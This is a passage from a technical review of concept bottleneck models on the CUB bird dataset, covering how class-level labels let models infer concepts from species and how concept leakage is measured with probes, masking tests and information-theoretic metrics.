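When plumage varies within a species, a label shared by the whole species can be wrong for some images. Suppose 20 of 60 goldfinch photographs show winter birds with brownish bellies, and the majority vote labels all 60 "yellow belly". A perfect belly detector would get 20 of these labels wrong, so its concept accuracy would be lower than that of a model that recognises the species and looks up its label. Comparing a model's "yellow belly" scores for a summer bird and a winter bird is more informative. If they are the same, belly colour isn't determining the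 scores.

### Playing cards

In both cases, the label is wrong for the image or can't be checked against it. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* by using synthetic images of three playing cards. The concepts are the individual cards, and the class is the hand in Three Card Poker. Every card labelled as present is visible.

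They made three versions of the dataset, each with 10,000 images. One draws cards at random from the full deck of 52, and another balances the six kinds of hand. Both have instance-level labels, since a pair, for example, can consist of many different cards. In the class-level version, each hand always contains the same three cards:

| Hand | Cards |
|---|---|
| Straight flush | 2, 3 and 4 of hearts |
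| Three of a kind | 4 of clubs, 4 of diamonds, 4 of spades |
| Straight | 3 of hearts, 4 of clubs, 5 of diamonds |
| Flush | 4, 6 and 9 of diamonds |
| Pair | 5 of clubs, 5 of diamonds, 10 of hearts |
| High card | 4 of spades, 5 of diamonds, 10 of hearts |

Here a lookup and a set of card detectors would both fit the labels perfectly. To see which the networks had learned, Furby and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces a score back through the network and divides it among the pixels. They calculated what share of the positive relevance on the three cards fell on the correct one. Relevance spread evenly over the cards would give about 33%.

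| Training images | Concept accuracy | Positive relevance on the right card | Impurity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random cards, instance-level | 99.93% | Mostly 70–80% | 0.21 |
| Balanced hands, instance-level | 99.91% | Mostly 70–80% | 0.19 |
| Fixed hands, class-level | 99.99% | Low for most cards, high for three | 0.26 |

The class-level models have the highest concept accuracy and the worst relevance maps. In pictures of the pair, their scores for the 5 of diamonds and the 10 of hearts both draw on the pixels of the 5 of clubs. That card appears in no other hand, so finding it is enough to identify the pair and infer the other two cards, which is the class-before-concept shortcut. This also explains why the 5 of clubs is one of the three cards with a high share of relevance. The models use its pixels to score all three cards in the hand, so the high share is not evidence of a separate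 detector for the 5 of clubs.

For the other two exceptions, the 4 of clubs and the 4 of spades, the maps pick out the right card even though the labels are class-level. Furby and colleagues conclude that accurate annotation and a wide variety of concept combinations matter more than the type of label. They still recommend instance-level labels because these make meaningful concepts far easier to learn.

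Variety in the card combinations does seem to matter, but the 5 of diamonds shows that a little is not enough. It appears with different cards in three hands, and the model still relied on the 5 of clubs in the pair. The experiment cannot fully separate the effect of variety from the effect of label type, because the class-level version has only six combinations of cards and also uses a different type of label.

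The impurity score in the table measures how much the predicted concepts differ from the true ones in how well they predict each other, with 0 meaning no difference. It rises by only 0.05 to 0.07 in the class-level version, with standard deviations of 0.02 to 0.03, while the relevance maps change drastically. Part of the rise is ordinary leakage through soft scores. For instance, the soft score for the 4 of clubs predicts whether the 6 and 9 of diamonds are present, although neither ever appears in the same hand as the 4 of clubs.

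Furby and colleagues also tried this on CheXpert, a chest x-ray dataset. They made class-level versions using only the most common combination of three, four or five findings. Models trained on these versions highlighted similar areas for all the findings in an image, while models trained on the original labels produced distinct maps. The measurements were less clear. Even the best findings had just under 40% of their relevance inside the areas radiologists had outlined, and for some findings, such as lung opacity, the class-level models did better. Furby and colleagues suggest that a model that reads every finding from the same area will score well on whichever finding is there.

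### When concepts vary within a class

With instance-level labels, a model can no longer look up the exact concepts from the class. If it uses only the class, its best prediction for each concept is how often that concept occurs in the class. Its expected loss for concept $j$ is then $H(C_j|Y)$, the uncertainty about the concept that remains once the class is known.

For a concept present in half the images of every class, this is 1 bit per image, so a model gains a lot by examining the image. For a concept present in 98% of the images in some classes and 2% of the images in the others, it is only 0.14 bits. The incentive to use the shortcut therefore weakens gradually as concepts vary more within each class, and instance-level labels do not automatically remove that incentive.

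The same incentive also arises in medical diagnosis. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning with Class-Level Priors for Interpretable Medical Diagnosis* (2025) trains a concept predictor without labels for individual images, using the probability $P(c_m|y)$ that each concept appears in an image of a given class. To the extent that these probabilities are the only guide, the predictor can satisfy them as well by recognising the diagnosis and outputting its typical findings as by looking for each finding in the image.

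### Spurious correlations and reasoning shortcuts

A spurious correlation is a link between a cue and a label that holds in the training data but not elsewhere. To test how such correlations affect models, Koh and colleagues made TravelingBirds, a version of CUB in which they pasted each species onto its own kind of background and changed the pairing for the test. An ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the test images, while the CBMs misclassified 48–50%. According to Koh and colleagues, the CBMs did better because several species share each concept, so each concept is less closely tied to any one background.

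Testing a model on images with new backgrounds shows whether it relies on the old ones. The class-before-concept shortcut is harder to expose because species determines the concept labels exactly in the standard test set too. The cue to the species can also be sound, since a goldfinch's face is good evidence that the bird is a goldfinch. But the model shouldn't use the face as a measurement of the wings. A network can have both faults if it recognises the species from the background and then infers the concepts from the species.

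Reasoning shortcuts are a different problem, known from neuro-symbolic systems, in which a neural network extracts concepts and logical rules turn them into a prediction. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) describe them as wrong concepts that still produce the right labels, which arise when the concepts have no direct supervision. They give the example of a self-driving car with the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light". If the network labels pedestrians as red lights, the car still stops when it should. But if a new rule lets the car pass a red light in an emergency when there are no pedestrians, the same mistake could kill a pedestrian.

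*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces these errors to symmetries in the rules. Suppose the only rule is that the digits in two images must add up to 3. A network that reads every digit $d$ as $3-d$ also satisfies it, since 1 + 2 becomes 2 + 1 and 0 + 3 becomes 3 + 0.

*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) extends this to models that also learn the label predictor. In one task, the model predicts whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd, which it can do knowing only whether each digit is odd. With digits from 0 to 4, the task has 64 reasoning shortcuts if the rule is fixed and about 100,000 if the model has to learn it.

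Their main result gives a condition under which none of this can happen. Let $\alpha$ be the map from true concept values to predicted ones, $\beta$ the map from predicted concepts to the class, and $\beta^*$ the correct rule. Count the deterministic pairs $(\alpha, \beta)$ that satisfy

$$\beta(\alpha(c)) = \beta^*(c) \quad \text{for every combination } c \text{ in the training data}$$

and subtract the pairs with the intended meaning. In an intended pair, each predicted concept corresponds to one true concept, possibly under a different name, and $\beta$ takes the renaming into account. If nothing remains after the subtraction, every model that fits the class labels as well as possible has the intended meaning.

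The theorem assumes that the input determines the concepts and that the concepts determine the class. It also assumes that the label predictor never gains confidence by spreading probability over two concept vectors that lead to different classes.

The experiments fit the theory. A CBM trained without concept labels reached an F1 score of 0.99 on the concepts when the task was to predict the sum itself, which allows no such shortcuts. On the odd-or-even task, it scored 0.90 on the class but only 0.09 on the concepts.

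Concept labels are the usual remedy for reasoning shortcuts, but class-level labels make the class-before-concept shortcut possible. A lookup model gets the species and the concept labels right on every combination it was trained on. Full concept supervision guarantees correct concepts only for combinations that the data cover, and CUB's class-level labels cover just 200. The lookup model outputs the wrong concepts for a yellow-crowned Blue Jay, so it counts as a shortcut under the definition of Bortolotti and colleagues, which applies to every possible combination. When a bird's legs are hidden, the image no longer determines their colour, which also violates the theorem's first assumption.

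### Experts infer unseen traits too

A birdwatcher who recognises a goldfinch by its face knows that it has black wings even if a branch hides them. A network that makes the same inference is usually correct, so it might seem unfair to fault it.

The inference is reasonable as a statement about the bird, but she cannot then use it as evidence for the species. Suppose the face makes the birdwatcher 80% sure that the bird is a goldfinch rather than a yellow warbler. If she then looks at the wings and sees that they are black, and she judges wing colour correctly 95% of the time, her confidence should rise to 98.7%. If she only infers that the wings are black, her confidence should stay at 80%, because she has learned nothing new.

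The same holds for a lookup model, which first guesses the species, $\hat{Y} = h(x)$, and then looks up the concepts for that species, $\hat{C} = t(\hat{Y})$. The concepts add no information about the true species beyond the initial guess, so $I(Y;\hat{C}|\hat{Y}) = 0$. If the guess is wrong, all the concepts will match the wrong species.

A birdwatcher can also say which traits she saw and which she inferred, but a standard CBM gives both the same kind of score. If the network has inferred a bone spur from the severity of the arthritis, a radiologist who sees a high score for "bone spur" beside a prediction of severe arthritis may mistake it for a separate finding that supports the diagnosis.

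## Where the accuracy on the CUB birds dataset comes from

Task accuracy and concept accuracy on CUB cannot show whether a model is using a lookup. In an audit published in October 2026, Saralajew and colleagues therefore measured how much information about the species passes through a model's concept scores, and which part of the photograph each score depends on.

### How well the labels describe the photographs

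Saralajew and colleagues found that the labels crowdworkers gave each image agree with the majority-vote labels for its species on about 82% of image–concept pairs. Bader and colleagues had earlier found 82.5%. Keeping only the annotations that workers marked as definite, about 55% of them, raises the agreement to just 84%, so workers' uncertainty explains little of the mismatch. In almost two thirds of the conflicts, the worker marked a concept as present but the species label is "absent", which can happen when a bird has unusual plumage. In the rest, the species label is "present" but the worker did not see the concept, for example because the bird's legs were hidden.

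Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a model can score well above 82% on the species labels only by predicting concepts that are typical of the species but not visible in the image. The CBM and CEM they trained on those labels both score about 95%.

This conclusion is too strong, because it assumes that the workers were right. Suppose every goldfinch photograph clearly shows black wings, and each worker has an 18% chance of a mistake. The majority vote is then correct for every image, and a perfect wing detector scores 100% against it, although the workers' labels match the vote only 82% of the time. Workers did make mistakes, such as labelling the belly and tail in one audited photograph that shows only a bird's head. The share of the 18% that comes from such errors is unknown, so a concept accuracy of 95% is a reason to suspect, but does not prove, that a model infers concepts from the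 species.

### Predicting the species from the true concepts

In the next test, Saralajew and colleagues used no images. They trained classifiers to predict the species from the workers' labels for the 112 concepts. They could not use the majority-vote labels, because those identify every species exactly. The best classifier, a small two-layer neural network, had a test accuracy of 37.5%, and other types of classifier did no better.

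Widely used CBMs and CEMs identify more than 70% of the species, about twice as many. Some of the difference is probably legitimate. A network that sees the image can measure how yellow a belly is, while the label is only yes or no. The labels are also noisy, and small errors matter when species are similar. If workers err independently on 18% of the concepts, someone choosing between two species that differ in three concepts will pick the wrong one about 9% of the time. The dataset has 200 species to choose from, and the classifiers had only about 24 training examples of each to learn how to allow for this noise.

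Saralajew and colleagues therefore treat 37.5% as the middle of a rough reference range, not as an upper limit on the accuracy a concept model could reach without leakage. The concept labels alone do not account for an accuracy of 75%, though this does not show that anything is wrong.

### Probing the concept scores

The additional information could reach the label predictor inside the concept scores or by another route. To find out which, Saralajew and colleagues fitted linear probes that predict the species from frozen parts of a trained model. One probe received the concept scores, another the same scores rounded to 0 or 1, and a third, for the CEM only, the concept vectors. They compared the results using three differences:

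- The bypass gap is the model's own task accuracy minus the accuracy of the probe on its scores. A large gap suggests that the model uses information that its scores do not contain.
- The encoding gap is the accuracy of the probe on the scores minus that of the probe on the rounded scores. It measures the species information that rounding removes.
- The embedding gap is the accuracy of the probe on the concept vectors minus that of the probe on the scores.

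| Model and training labels | Own accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores | Probe on vectors | Bypass gap | Encoding gap | Embedding gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, class-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | – | 3.6 | 0.6 | – |
| CEM, class-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% | 7.2 | 0.1 | 5.3 |
| CBM, per-image | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | – | 1.0 | 5.1 | – |
| CEM, per-image | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% | 15.3 | 13.5 | 16.3 |

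The CEM has the larger bypass gap under both kinds of label, and a probe on its vectors recovers most or all of the missing accuracy. The CEM's label predictor also receives these vectors, so a person who reads only the concept probabilities sees only part of the information behind the prediction.

The CBM's gap of 3.6 points needs a different explanation, because a plain CBM's label predictor receives only the concept scores. Saralajew and colleagues note that this predictor was trained together with the rest of the model, while the probe was fitted afterwards. If that difference in training accounts for the whole gap, the method can be off by three or four points, which makes the CEM's 7.2 points less striking. The 15.3-point gap under per-image labels is too large to explain this way.

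With class-level labels, rounding the scores lowers accuracy by less than one point, so almost none of the species information is in the decimals. The rounded scores still identify about 69% of the species, far more than the workers' labels do. A model that outputs the typical row for each species would produce this pattern.

Saralajew and colleagues also compared the CEM's rounded concepts for each test image with the rows of all 200 species. The nearest row differed in 3.9 of the 112 values on average and belonged to the correct species 70.5% of the time. The model's concept accuracy is 94.9%, so its output differs from the correct row in about 5.7 values on average. When the CEM gets concepts wrong, its output is therefore often closer to another species' row. A lookup based on a mistaken species would cause this, but ordinary detection errors can too.

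Per-image labels produce more of the usual kind of leakage. Rounding lowers the CBM's accuracy by 5.1 points and the CEM's by 13.5. Even after rounding, the CBM's predicted concepts identify 52.1% of the species, compared with 37.5% for the labels it was trained to predict. Training on many images may have averaged out some of the workers' mistakes, or the network may have inferred concepts from the species. The probes cannot tell these explanations apart.

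### Restricting each score to a small patch

The receptive field of a feature is the area of the image that can influence it. In an ordinary image network such as ResNet50, it covers most or all of the image, so a "black wings" score can depend on the bird's face or the background. BagNet is designed to prevent this by making each feature depend only on a small square patch. In these experiments, the patches were 33, 17 or 9 pixels wide, in images of 224 by 224 pixels.

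Saralajew and colleagues built a series of models that compare every position in the image with a learned vector for each concept and use the best match as the concept score. They trained most of the models only on class-level concept labels, with no species loss, and then used a linear probe to measure how much information the frozen scores contained about the species. "Separate" in the table means the model computes different features for each concept.

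| Image network | Features | Training | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy of probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Separate | Concepts only | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | Separate | Concepts only | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet, 17 pixels | Separate | Concepts only | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet, 9 pixels | Separate | Concepts only | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| ResNet50 | Shared | Concepts only | 82.5% | 64.7% |
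| BagNet, 33 pixels | Shared | Concepts only | 77.2% | 20.6% |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | Separate | Joint | 70.6% | 55.0% |

The first row shows that concept scores can identify 72% of the species without any species loss in training. Class-level concept labels are enough to produce this result, as expected if they reward recognising the species.

Going from ResNet50 to 33-pixel patches reduces the probe's accuracy by 29 points. Saralajew and colleagues attribute most of the species information in the ResNet50 scores to evidence from outside a local patch. Part of the drop comes from less accurate concept predictions, since the number of wrong concept values also rises from about 5 to 11 per image. A small patch can miss the shape of a bill or the pattern of a wing, so a model may lose relevant evidence for a concept as well as irrelevant evidence. The two networks may also differ in ways other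 than their receptive fields.

The effect of joint training is clearer, since the network stays the same. Adding the species loss to the 33-pixel model raises the probe's species accuracy from 43% to 55% but lowers concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%, which means 33 wrong concept values per image instead of 11.

The audit also found that the lengths of the vectors from which an ordinary CBM computes its scores accounted for 99.7% of the variation in those scores. Fixing the lengths reduced task accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4% but hardly changed concept accuracy, which Saralajew and colleagues take as evidence that the lengths carry species information. However, no model in the table uses vector length, and the ResNet50 scores still identify 72% of the species. The drop may therefore have more to do with the difficulty of training a classifier on scores confined to a narrow range.

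The 33-pixel model trained only on concepts comes closest to the reference figure of 37.5%. The same design reaches 25.2% when trained on per-image labels. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that the first model's scores carry about as much species information as the concept labels. The scores may still carry different information from the labels. One can trace each of the model's scores to the patch that produced it.

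### The head as a proxy for the rest of the bird

CUB's part annotations let researchers check whether a "yellow belly" score comes from the belly. Saralajew and colleagues took the highest-scoring patch and counted a hit if its centre lay within about 34 pixels of the right part, a circle covering about 7% of the image. They included a concept only if it was present, the annotator was fairly certain of it, the model predicted it and the part was visible. This left about 68,000 cases for the model trained on class-level labels and 77,000 for the one trained on per-image labels.

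| Body part | Hits with class-level labels | Hits with per-image labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level labels, the model's scores for body, wing and tail concepts come mostly from the bird's head. The head is highly distinctive, so under these labels it predicts a goldfinch's wing colour as reliably as its bill shape. Using small patches prevents the model from combining evidence across the whole bird, but does not determine which patch it uses.

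Per-image labels shift the scores towards the right parts, although the results for tails and legs remain very poor. A stricter test used pairs of concepts with the same description, such as a white belly and a white throat, and checked whether the patch was closer to the right part than to the other one. The patch was closer to the right part in 56.9% of cases with per-image labels and 51.9% with class-level labels, where chance is 50%. Better labels therefore help, but not enough to make the scores reliable measurements of individual parts.

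Huang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models*, had already found that ordinary CBMs localise concepts poorly. They applied Grad-CAM++, which uses a network's gradients to estimate which areas of an image influenced an output, and drew a 90-by-90-pixel box around the strongest point. The box contained the correct body part in only 11.7% to 26.2% of cases, depending on which of eight image networks they used. The same models identified the species correctly in 77% to 82% of cases.

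If the images were 224 pixels wide, as is usual for these networks, the box covers 16% of the picture, so some of the models did no better than a randomly placed box. Hard CBMs got between 10.4% and 28.1%, which supports the argument that rounding the concept scores does not make them depend on the right evidence. Grad-CAM++ maps are approximate, and their errors could partly explain the low figures. The BagNet results do not have this weakness, because each concept score comes from a known patch of the image.

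### Covering the part that should matter

A more direct test is to hide a body part and see whether its concept score changes. In one example from Huang and colleagues, a CBM gave "grey forehead" a probability of 86.4%, and still gave it 82.7% after they removed the bird's head from the picture.

Saralajew and colleagues did this systematically by blurring the part for each concept present in an image. The CEM's concept probability fell by 0.034 on average, only 0.017 more than when they blurred a random area and 0.003 more than when they blurred an unrelated part. Yet the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases, and someone reading the concept probabilities would see almost no reason for the change.

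Probabilities can make a model look less sensitive than it is, because they flatten out near 1. When the logit falls from 7 to 4, the probability drops by less than 0.02. This may partly explain why the average drop is small, but it does not explain why blurring the correct part has nearly the same effect as blurring an unrelated one.

The 33-pixel BagNet model responded much more strongly to blurring. Blurring the correct part lowered its scores, which range from −1 to 1, by 0.437, or 0.355 more than blurring a random area. Most of this drop came from the head, where blurring lowered the scores by 0.755, compared with 0.135 for other parts. The model depends on local evidence, but often from the wrong part of the bird.

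Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, blacked out parts of images from several datasets and measured the average change in the concept scores. In the table, "relevant" means they covered the part or object the concept describes, and "irrelevant" means they covered a different one. COCO contains images of everyday scenes, with objects as concepts. In the synthetic images, each position holds a square or a triangle, and the shape at one position doesn't help predict the shape at another.

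| Dataset and model | Change after relevant mask | Change after irrelevant mask |
|---|---|---|
| CUB, CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| CUB, CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 |
| COCO, CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Synthetic shapes, CBM | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Synthetic shapes, CEM | 0.380 | 0.355 |

On CUB, the concept scores change by almost the same amount whichever part of the bird the mask covers. The changes are small partly because the average includes concepts absent from the bird, whose scores are already low. Filling the masks with an average colour instead of black gave similar results. On the synthetic shapes, where no concept predicts another, the same kind of CBM responds almost ten times as strongly to the relevant mask. This suggests that correlations among the concepts in CUB are a large part of the problem.

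Passing this test does not guarantee good behaviour in general, since Raman and colleagues could still completely reverse the CBM's predictions on the synthetic shapes with carefully chosen changes outside the relevant area. They recommend CEMs partly because these changes affected CEMs less. The masking results do not support that advice, because a CEM responds about equally to both masks even on the synthetic shapes, and on CUB its scores barely change with either.

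Class-level labels cannot be the only cause, because CBMs that never use them have similar problems. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model*, tested two models that get their concepts from language and vision-language models instead of human annotators. Deleting the relevant part of a CUB image left the concept score at 87% of its original value in one model and 90% in the other. In the first model, the score fell from roughly 0.86 to 0.75. These percentages understate the models' sensitivity, because a sigmoid score is still 0.5 when the logit drops to zero.

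### Changing one feature of a bird

Masked images look unnatural, and a network may respond to the mask itself. The SUB benchmark of Bader and colleagues avoids this by changing a bird's features instead of hiding them, as in its Blue Jay with a yellow crown. It has 38,400 generated images, 50 for each of 768 combinations of a species and a new attribute.

Image generators tend to draw an ordinary Blue Jay when prompted for one with a yellow crown. Bader and colleagues therefore generated two pictures in parallel from the same random noise, one of a Blue Jay with a yellow crown and one of any bird with a yellow crown. In the early steps, they averaged the two wherever the generator's predictions were similar, then gradually let them separate, and discarded the second picture. They made 500 images for each combination of species and attribute, kept the 50 that a vision-language model scored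 highest for the new attribute, and had people check a sample. Volunteers later picked the intended attribute from a list 94.0% of the time.

They tested models on the 17 new attributes that are also among the usual 112 concepts. The third column below is the share of cases in which the model still predicted the attribute that had been replaced.

| Model and training labels | New attribute reported | Old attribute still reported | Concept accuracy on CUB |
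|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM, class-level | 40.8% | 48.4% | 96.7% |
| Joint CBM, class-level | 34.3% | 46.0% | 96.9% |
| CEM, class-level | 45.7% | 12.8% | 81.3% |
| Independent CBM, per-image | 32.8% | 26.4% | 85.3% |
| Joint CBM, per-image | 27.1% | 32.9% | 86.0% |

Both CBMs trained on class-level labels predicted the old attribute, which was no longer in the picture, more often than the new one, which was. This is strong evidence that they infer concepts from the species. Bader and colleagues stress that every model detected the new attribute less often than the 50% expected from guessing, but that comparison is less informative because a model that seldom predicts any concept would also fall below 50%.

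The CEM does better on this comparison, reporting the new attribute more than three times as often as the old one. But its concept accuracy on CUB was only 81.3%, compared with 94.9% for the CEM in the audit, so the two models may behave quite differently. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with a CEM that had 96% concept accuracy. That model reported 32.6% of the new attributes and still reported 47.7% of the old ones.

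Training on per-image labels made the CBMs predict the old attribute less often, but they also missed more of the new attributes. These results are less encouraging than BagNet's localisation results. Real birds of the same species mostly look alike, so even accurate labels for each photograph would give a network few chances to learn that a Blue Jay's crown could be yellow.

Some of the failures may occur because the images are generated, or because familiar features are harder to recognise in unfamiliar combinations. People handled both easily, though they had the advantage of choosing from a short list. It isn't obvious why either difficulty would make a network predict a blue crown for a bird with a yellow one.

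### What a CUB score can show

Task accuracy on CUB measures how well the whole model identifies birds, but not whether the information came from the named concepts, other features, or vectors that the user never sees. A new CBM that gains two points of accuracy may have better concept detectors, or it may make more use of image information outside the named concepts.

Concept accuracy measured against class-level labels shows how closely the scores match the typical description of the species. A low value means the scores fail to describe even the average bird, but a high value does not show that the model detected anything. When Saralajew and colleagues graded the CEM trained on class-level labels against the workers' labels, its concept accuracy fell from 94.9% to 81.2%. The CEM trained on the workers' labels scored 79.8% on those labels and 84.1% on the class-level labels, which it had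 never seen. They take this as a sign that training on noisy labels for each image still recovers the typical attributes of a species, but a model that partly infers concepts from the species would show the same pattern.

They recommend reporting task accuracy alongside the accuracy of a probe on the frozen scores, the species accuracy achievable from the true concept labels and, where possible, a localisation or occlusion test. These measures would distinguish between models that the usual two numbers cannot tell apart. They would not show whether correcting a concept helps, which the audit did not test. The audit's argument is that a person who corrects a "yellow belly" score after looking at the belly may be changing a number that the label predictor uses as evidence about the head, but how much harm this does in practice has not been measured.

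Poor results on CUB do not show that concept bottlenecks fail in general. The audit covers only this dataset, whose labels are noisy and whose concepts are closely tied to species. In the playing-card experiments of Furby and colleagues, where the labels were accurate and the cards appeared in many combinations, ordinary CBMs based their scores mostly on the right card.

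## How leakage is measured

Concept accuracy cannot detect leakage, because it depends only on whether each score falls on the right side of 0.5. Suppose a model gives "black wings" a score of 0.97 for Scott's orioles, 0.90 for goldfinches, 0.12 for yellow warblers and 0.05 for cardinals. Every score rounds to the correct value, so concept accuracy is 100%, even though the unrounded wing score alone identifies the species.

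Other common measures of concept quality miss this too. F1 also uses rounded scores. AUC doesn't, but it only measures how often birds with black wings score higher than birds without them, so swapping the scores of the orioles and the goldfinches would leave it unchanged. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that recognises men partly by storing the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". That score could still be on the right side of 0.5 for every person.

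To find leakage, one has to compare what a score reveals with what the true concept reveals.

### CTL and ICL

The concepts-task leakage (CTL) of Parisini and colleagues makes this comparison for the class. For concept $i$ it is

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \frac{1}{H(Y)}\Big[I(Y;\hat{C}_i) - I(Y;C_i)\Big]$$

and the CTL of a model is the average over its concepts. Dividing by $H(Y)$ turns bits into a share of the total uncertainty about the class.

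With four equally likely species, $H(Y)$ is 2 bits. The wing score above has a different value for each species, so it carries all 2 bits of information about the species, while the true concept "black wings" carries 1. The wing score's CTL is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. If the model also has a bill score that takes only the values 0 and 1 and is always right, that score has a CTL of 0, and the model's average CTL is 0.25.

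Interconcept leakage (ICL) uses another concept in place of the class and averages over pairs of concepts. The shape of the bill can be determined from the wing score but not from the true wing colour, so this pair leaks one bit.

Espinosa Zarlenga's formal definition of interconcept leakage (ICL) compares one concept's predicted score with another concept's true value, while *Measuring What Matters* describes ICL as a comparison between two predicted scores. The second version also picks up variation unrelated to either concept. For example, if blurry photographs lower every score a little, any two scores will predict each other slightly.

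CTL values from different datasets are hard to compare. With 200 equally common species, $H(Y)$ is 7.6 bits and a yes-or-no concept can supply at most 1 bit, so a score can carry much more information about the species than the concept does. With only two classes, a concept that determines the class has a CTL of at most 0.

CTL is also a net figure, as the chain rule for mutual information shows:

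$$I(\hat{C}_i;Y) - I(C_i;Y) = I(\hat{C}_i;Y|C_i) - I(C_i;Y|\hat{C}_i)$$

The first term on the right is the information that the score adds to the true concept. The other term is the information in the true concept that the score has lost. A concept predictor can lose some whenever it makes mistakes. Suppose the "black wings" score tracks bill shape instead, and is 0.9 for goldfinches and cardinals and 0.1 for orioles and warblers. It carries 1 bit about the species, as much as true wing colour, so its CTL is 0 even though it has nothing to do with wings. ICL would detect this, and so would concept accuracy, which is only 50%.

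### Estimating information from a finite sample

Nobody knows the true distribution of the scores, so we have to estimate $I(\hat{C}_i;Y)$ from a sample of images. Sorting the scores into bins works poorly, because a bin from 0.9 to 1.0 would put the orioles and the goldfinches together.

Parisini and colleagues use the KSG method, named after Kraskov, Stögbauer and Grassberger, which relies on distances between neighbouring data points. In the usual version for a continuous score and a class, one takes each image in turn and finds, say, the three closest scores from images of the same class. One then counts how many images of any class have scores within that distance. The estimate is roughly the average of

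$$\log_2 \frac{\text{share of the image's class among nearby scores}}{\text{share of the image's class in the whole sample}}$$

If only goldfinches have scores near 0.90, the local share is 100% and the overall share is 25%, which gives $\log_2 4$ = 2 bits. If orioles and goldfinches had the same range of scores, the local share would be about 50% and the result about 1 bit. (The actual formula replaces the logarithm with a similar function that corrects for small counts.)

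Because the distances adapt to the data, the method can detect a gap of 0.001 as easily as a gap of 0.1, provided the scores vary little within each class. This sensitivity is useful because a label predictor with large weights can exploit tiny gaps. The same sensitivity means that CTL can count information the label predictor never uses, as with a linear label predictor in Lockhart and colleagues' four-cluster example.

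### What Parisini and colleagues found with the scores

Parisini and colleagues report that CTL and ICL strongly predict how a model behaves under interventions, and that they are more robust and reliable than earlier measures. Leakage should affect interventions because a leaky label predictor depends on fine differences between scores, and a person erases those differences by setting a score to exactly 0 or 1.

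They also used the scores to identify the causes of leakage described earlier, such as weak concept supervision and an overly simple label predictor. CEMs leaked substantially under every hyperparameter setting they chose, presumably because raising $\lambda$ directly constrains the vectors that the label predictor receives only weakly.

### Impurity scores and irrelevant concepts

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues proposed an older pair of measures that do not use the class in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023). The paper calls excess information about other concepts "impurity".

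For the oracle impurity score, one trains a classifier for every pair of concepts to predict the true value of concept $j$ from the score for concept $i$, and records its AUC in a table. A matching table uses the true value of concept $i$ as the input. The impurity is the overall size of the difference between the two tables:

$$\mathrm{OIS} = \frac{2}{k}\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}\big(\mathrm{AUC}(\hat{c}_i \to c_j) - \mathrm{AUC}(c_i \to c_j)\big)^2}$$

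In the four-species example, the leaky wing score predicts bill shape with an AUC of 1, and true wing colour predicts it with an AUC of 0.5. If the bill score is exact, the other entries match and the impurity is 0.5. Squaring the differences removes their sign, so a score that predicts another concept less well than the true label does raises the impurity as much as one that predicts it better by the same amount. An inaccurate concept predictor can therefore look impure without leaking anything.

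The niche impurity score measures information spread over several concept scores. For each concept, one removes the scores most closely tied to it, called its niche, and tries to predict the concept from the rest. This can reveal information that no single score contains. But the method does not subtract the information that the true concepts carry about each other. Yellow bellies and yellow breasts often occur together in birds, for example, so even a model without leakage would look impure.

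*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* takes a more direct approach, which extends the experiment of Margeloiu and colleagues with one clinical concept instead of ten. It sorts the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the class, starting with the weakest. It then trains two linear classifiers to predict the class from the first $\ell$ concepts, one on the predicted scores and the other on the true values, and subtracts their F1 scores:

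$$\mathrm{gap}_\ell = F_1^{\text{predicted}}(\ell) - F_1^{\text{true}}(\ell)$$

A large gap for small $\ell$ means that scores for nearly irrelevant concepts identify the class. Because each classifier receives several scores at once, the method can detect a class encoded in the order of two scores. It misses information that a linear classifier cannot extract, but this limitation matters less if the label predictor is also linear.

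In *Measuring and Addressing Information Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schoen, Abeloos and Herbin (2025) define leakage differently, as decisions that rest on information irrelevant to the class, and measure it with the Irrelevant Concept Contribution. After comparing architectures, training strategies and decision processes, they conclude that a model can match the best image classifiers on commonly used datasets while using only relevant concepts that contribute positively to the decision.

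They describe their metric as the first to quantify leakage in CBMs directly, although CTL and ICL had appeared about six months earlier. The two approaches can disagree. "Black wings" is relevant to recognising a goldfinch, so counting the contribution of irrelevant concepts would miss information about the bill hidden in the decimals of the wing score. A model may also give weight to an irrelevant concept whose score contains no hidden information, for instance because the concept happens to correlate with the class in the training data.

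### Information beyond all the true concepts

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, consider all the concepts together. Their measure is the information that the predicted scores provide about the class once all the true concept values are known:

$$I(Y;\hat{C}|C) = H(Y|C) - H(Y|\hat{C},C)$$

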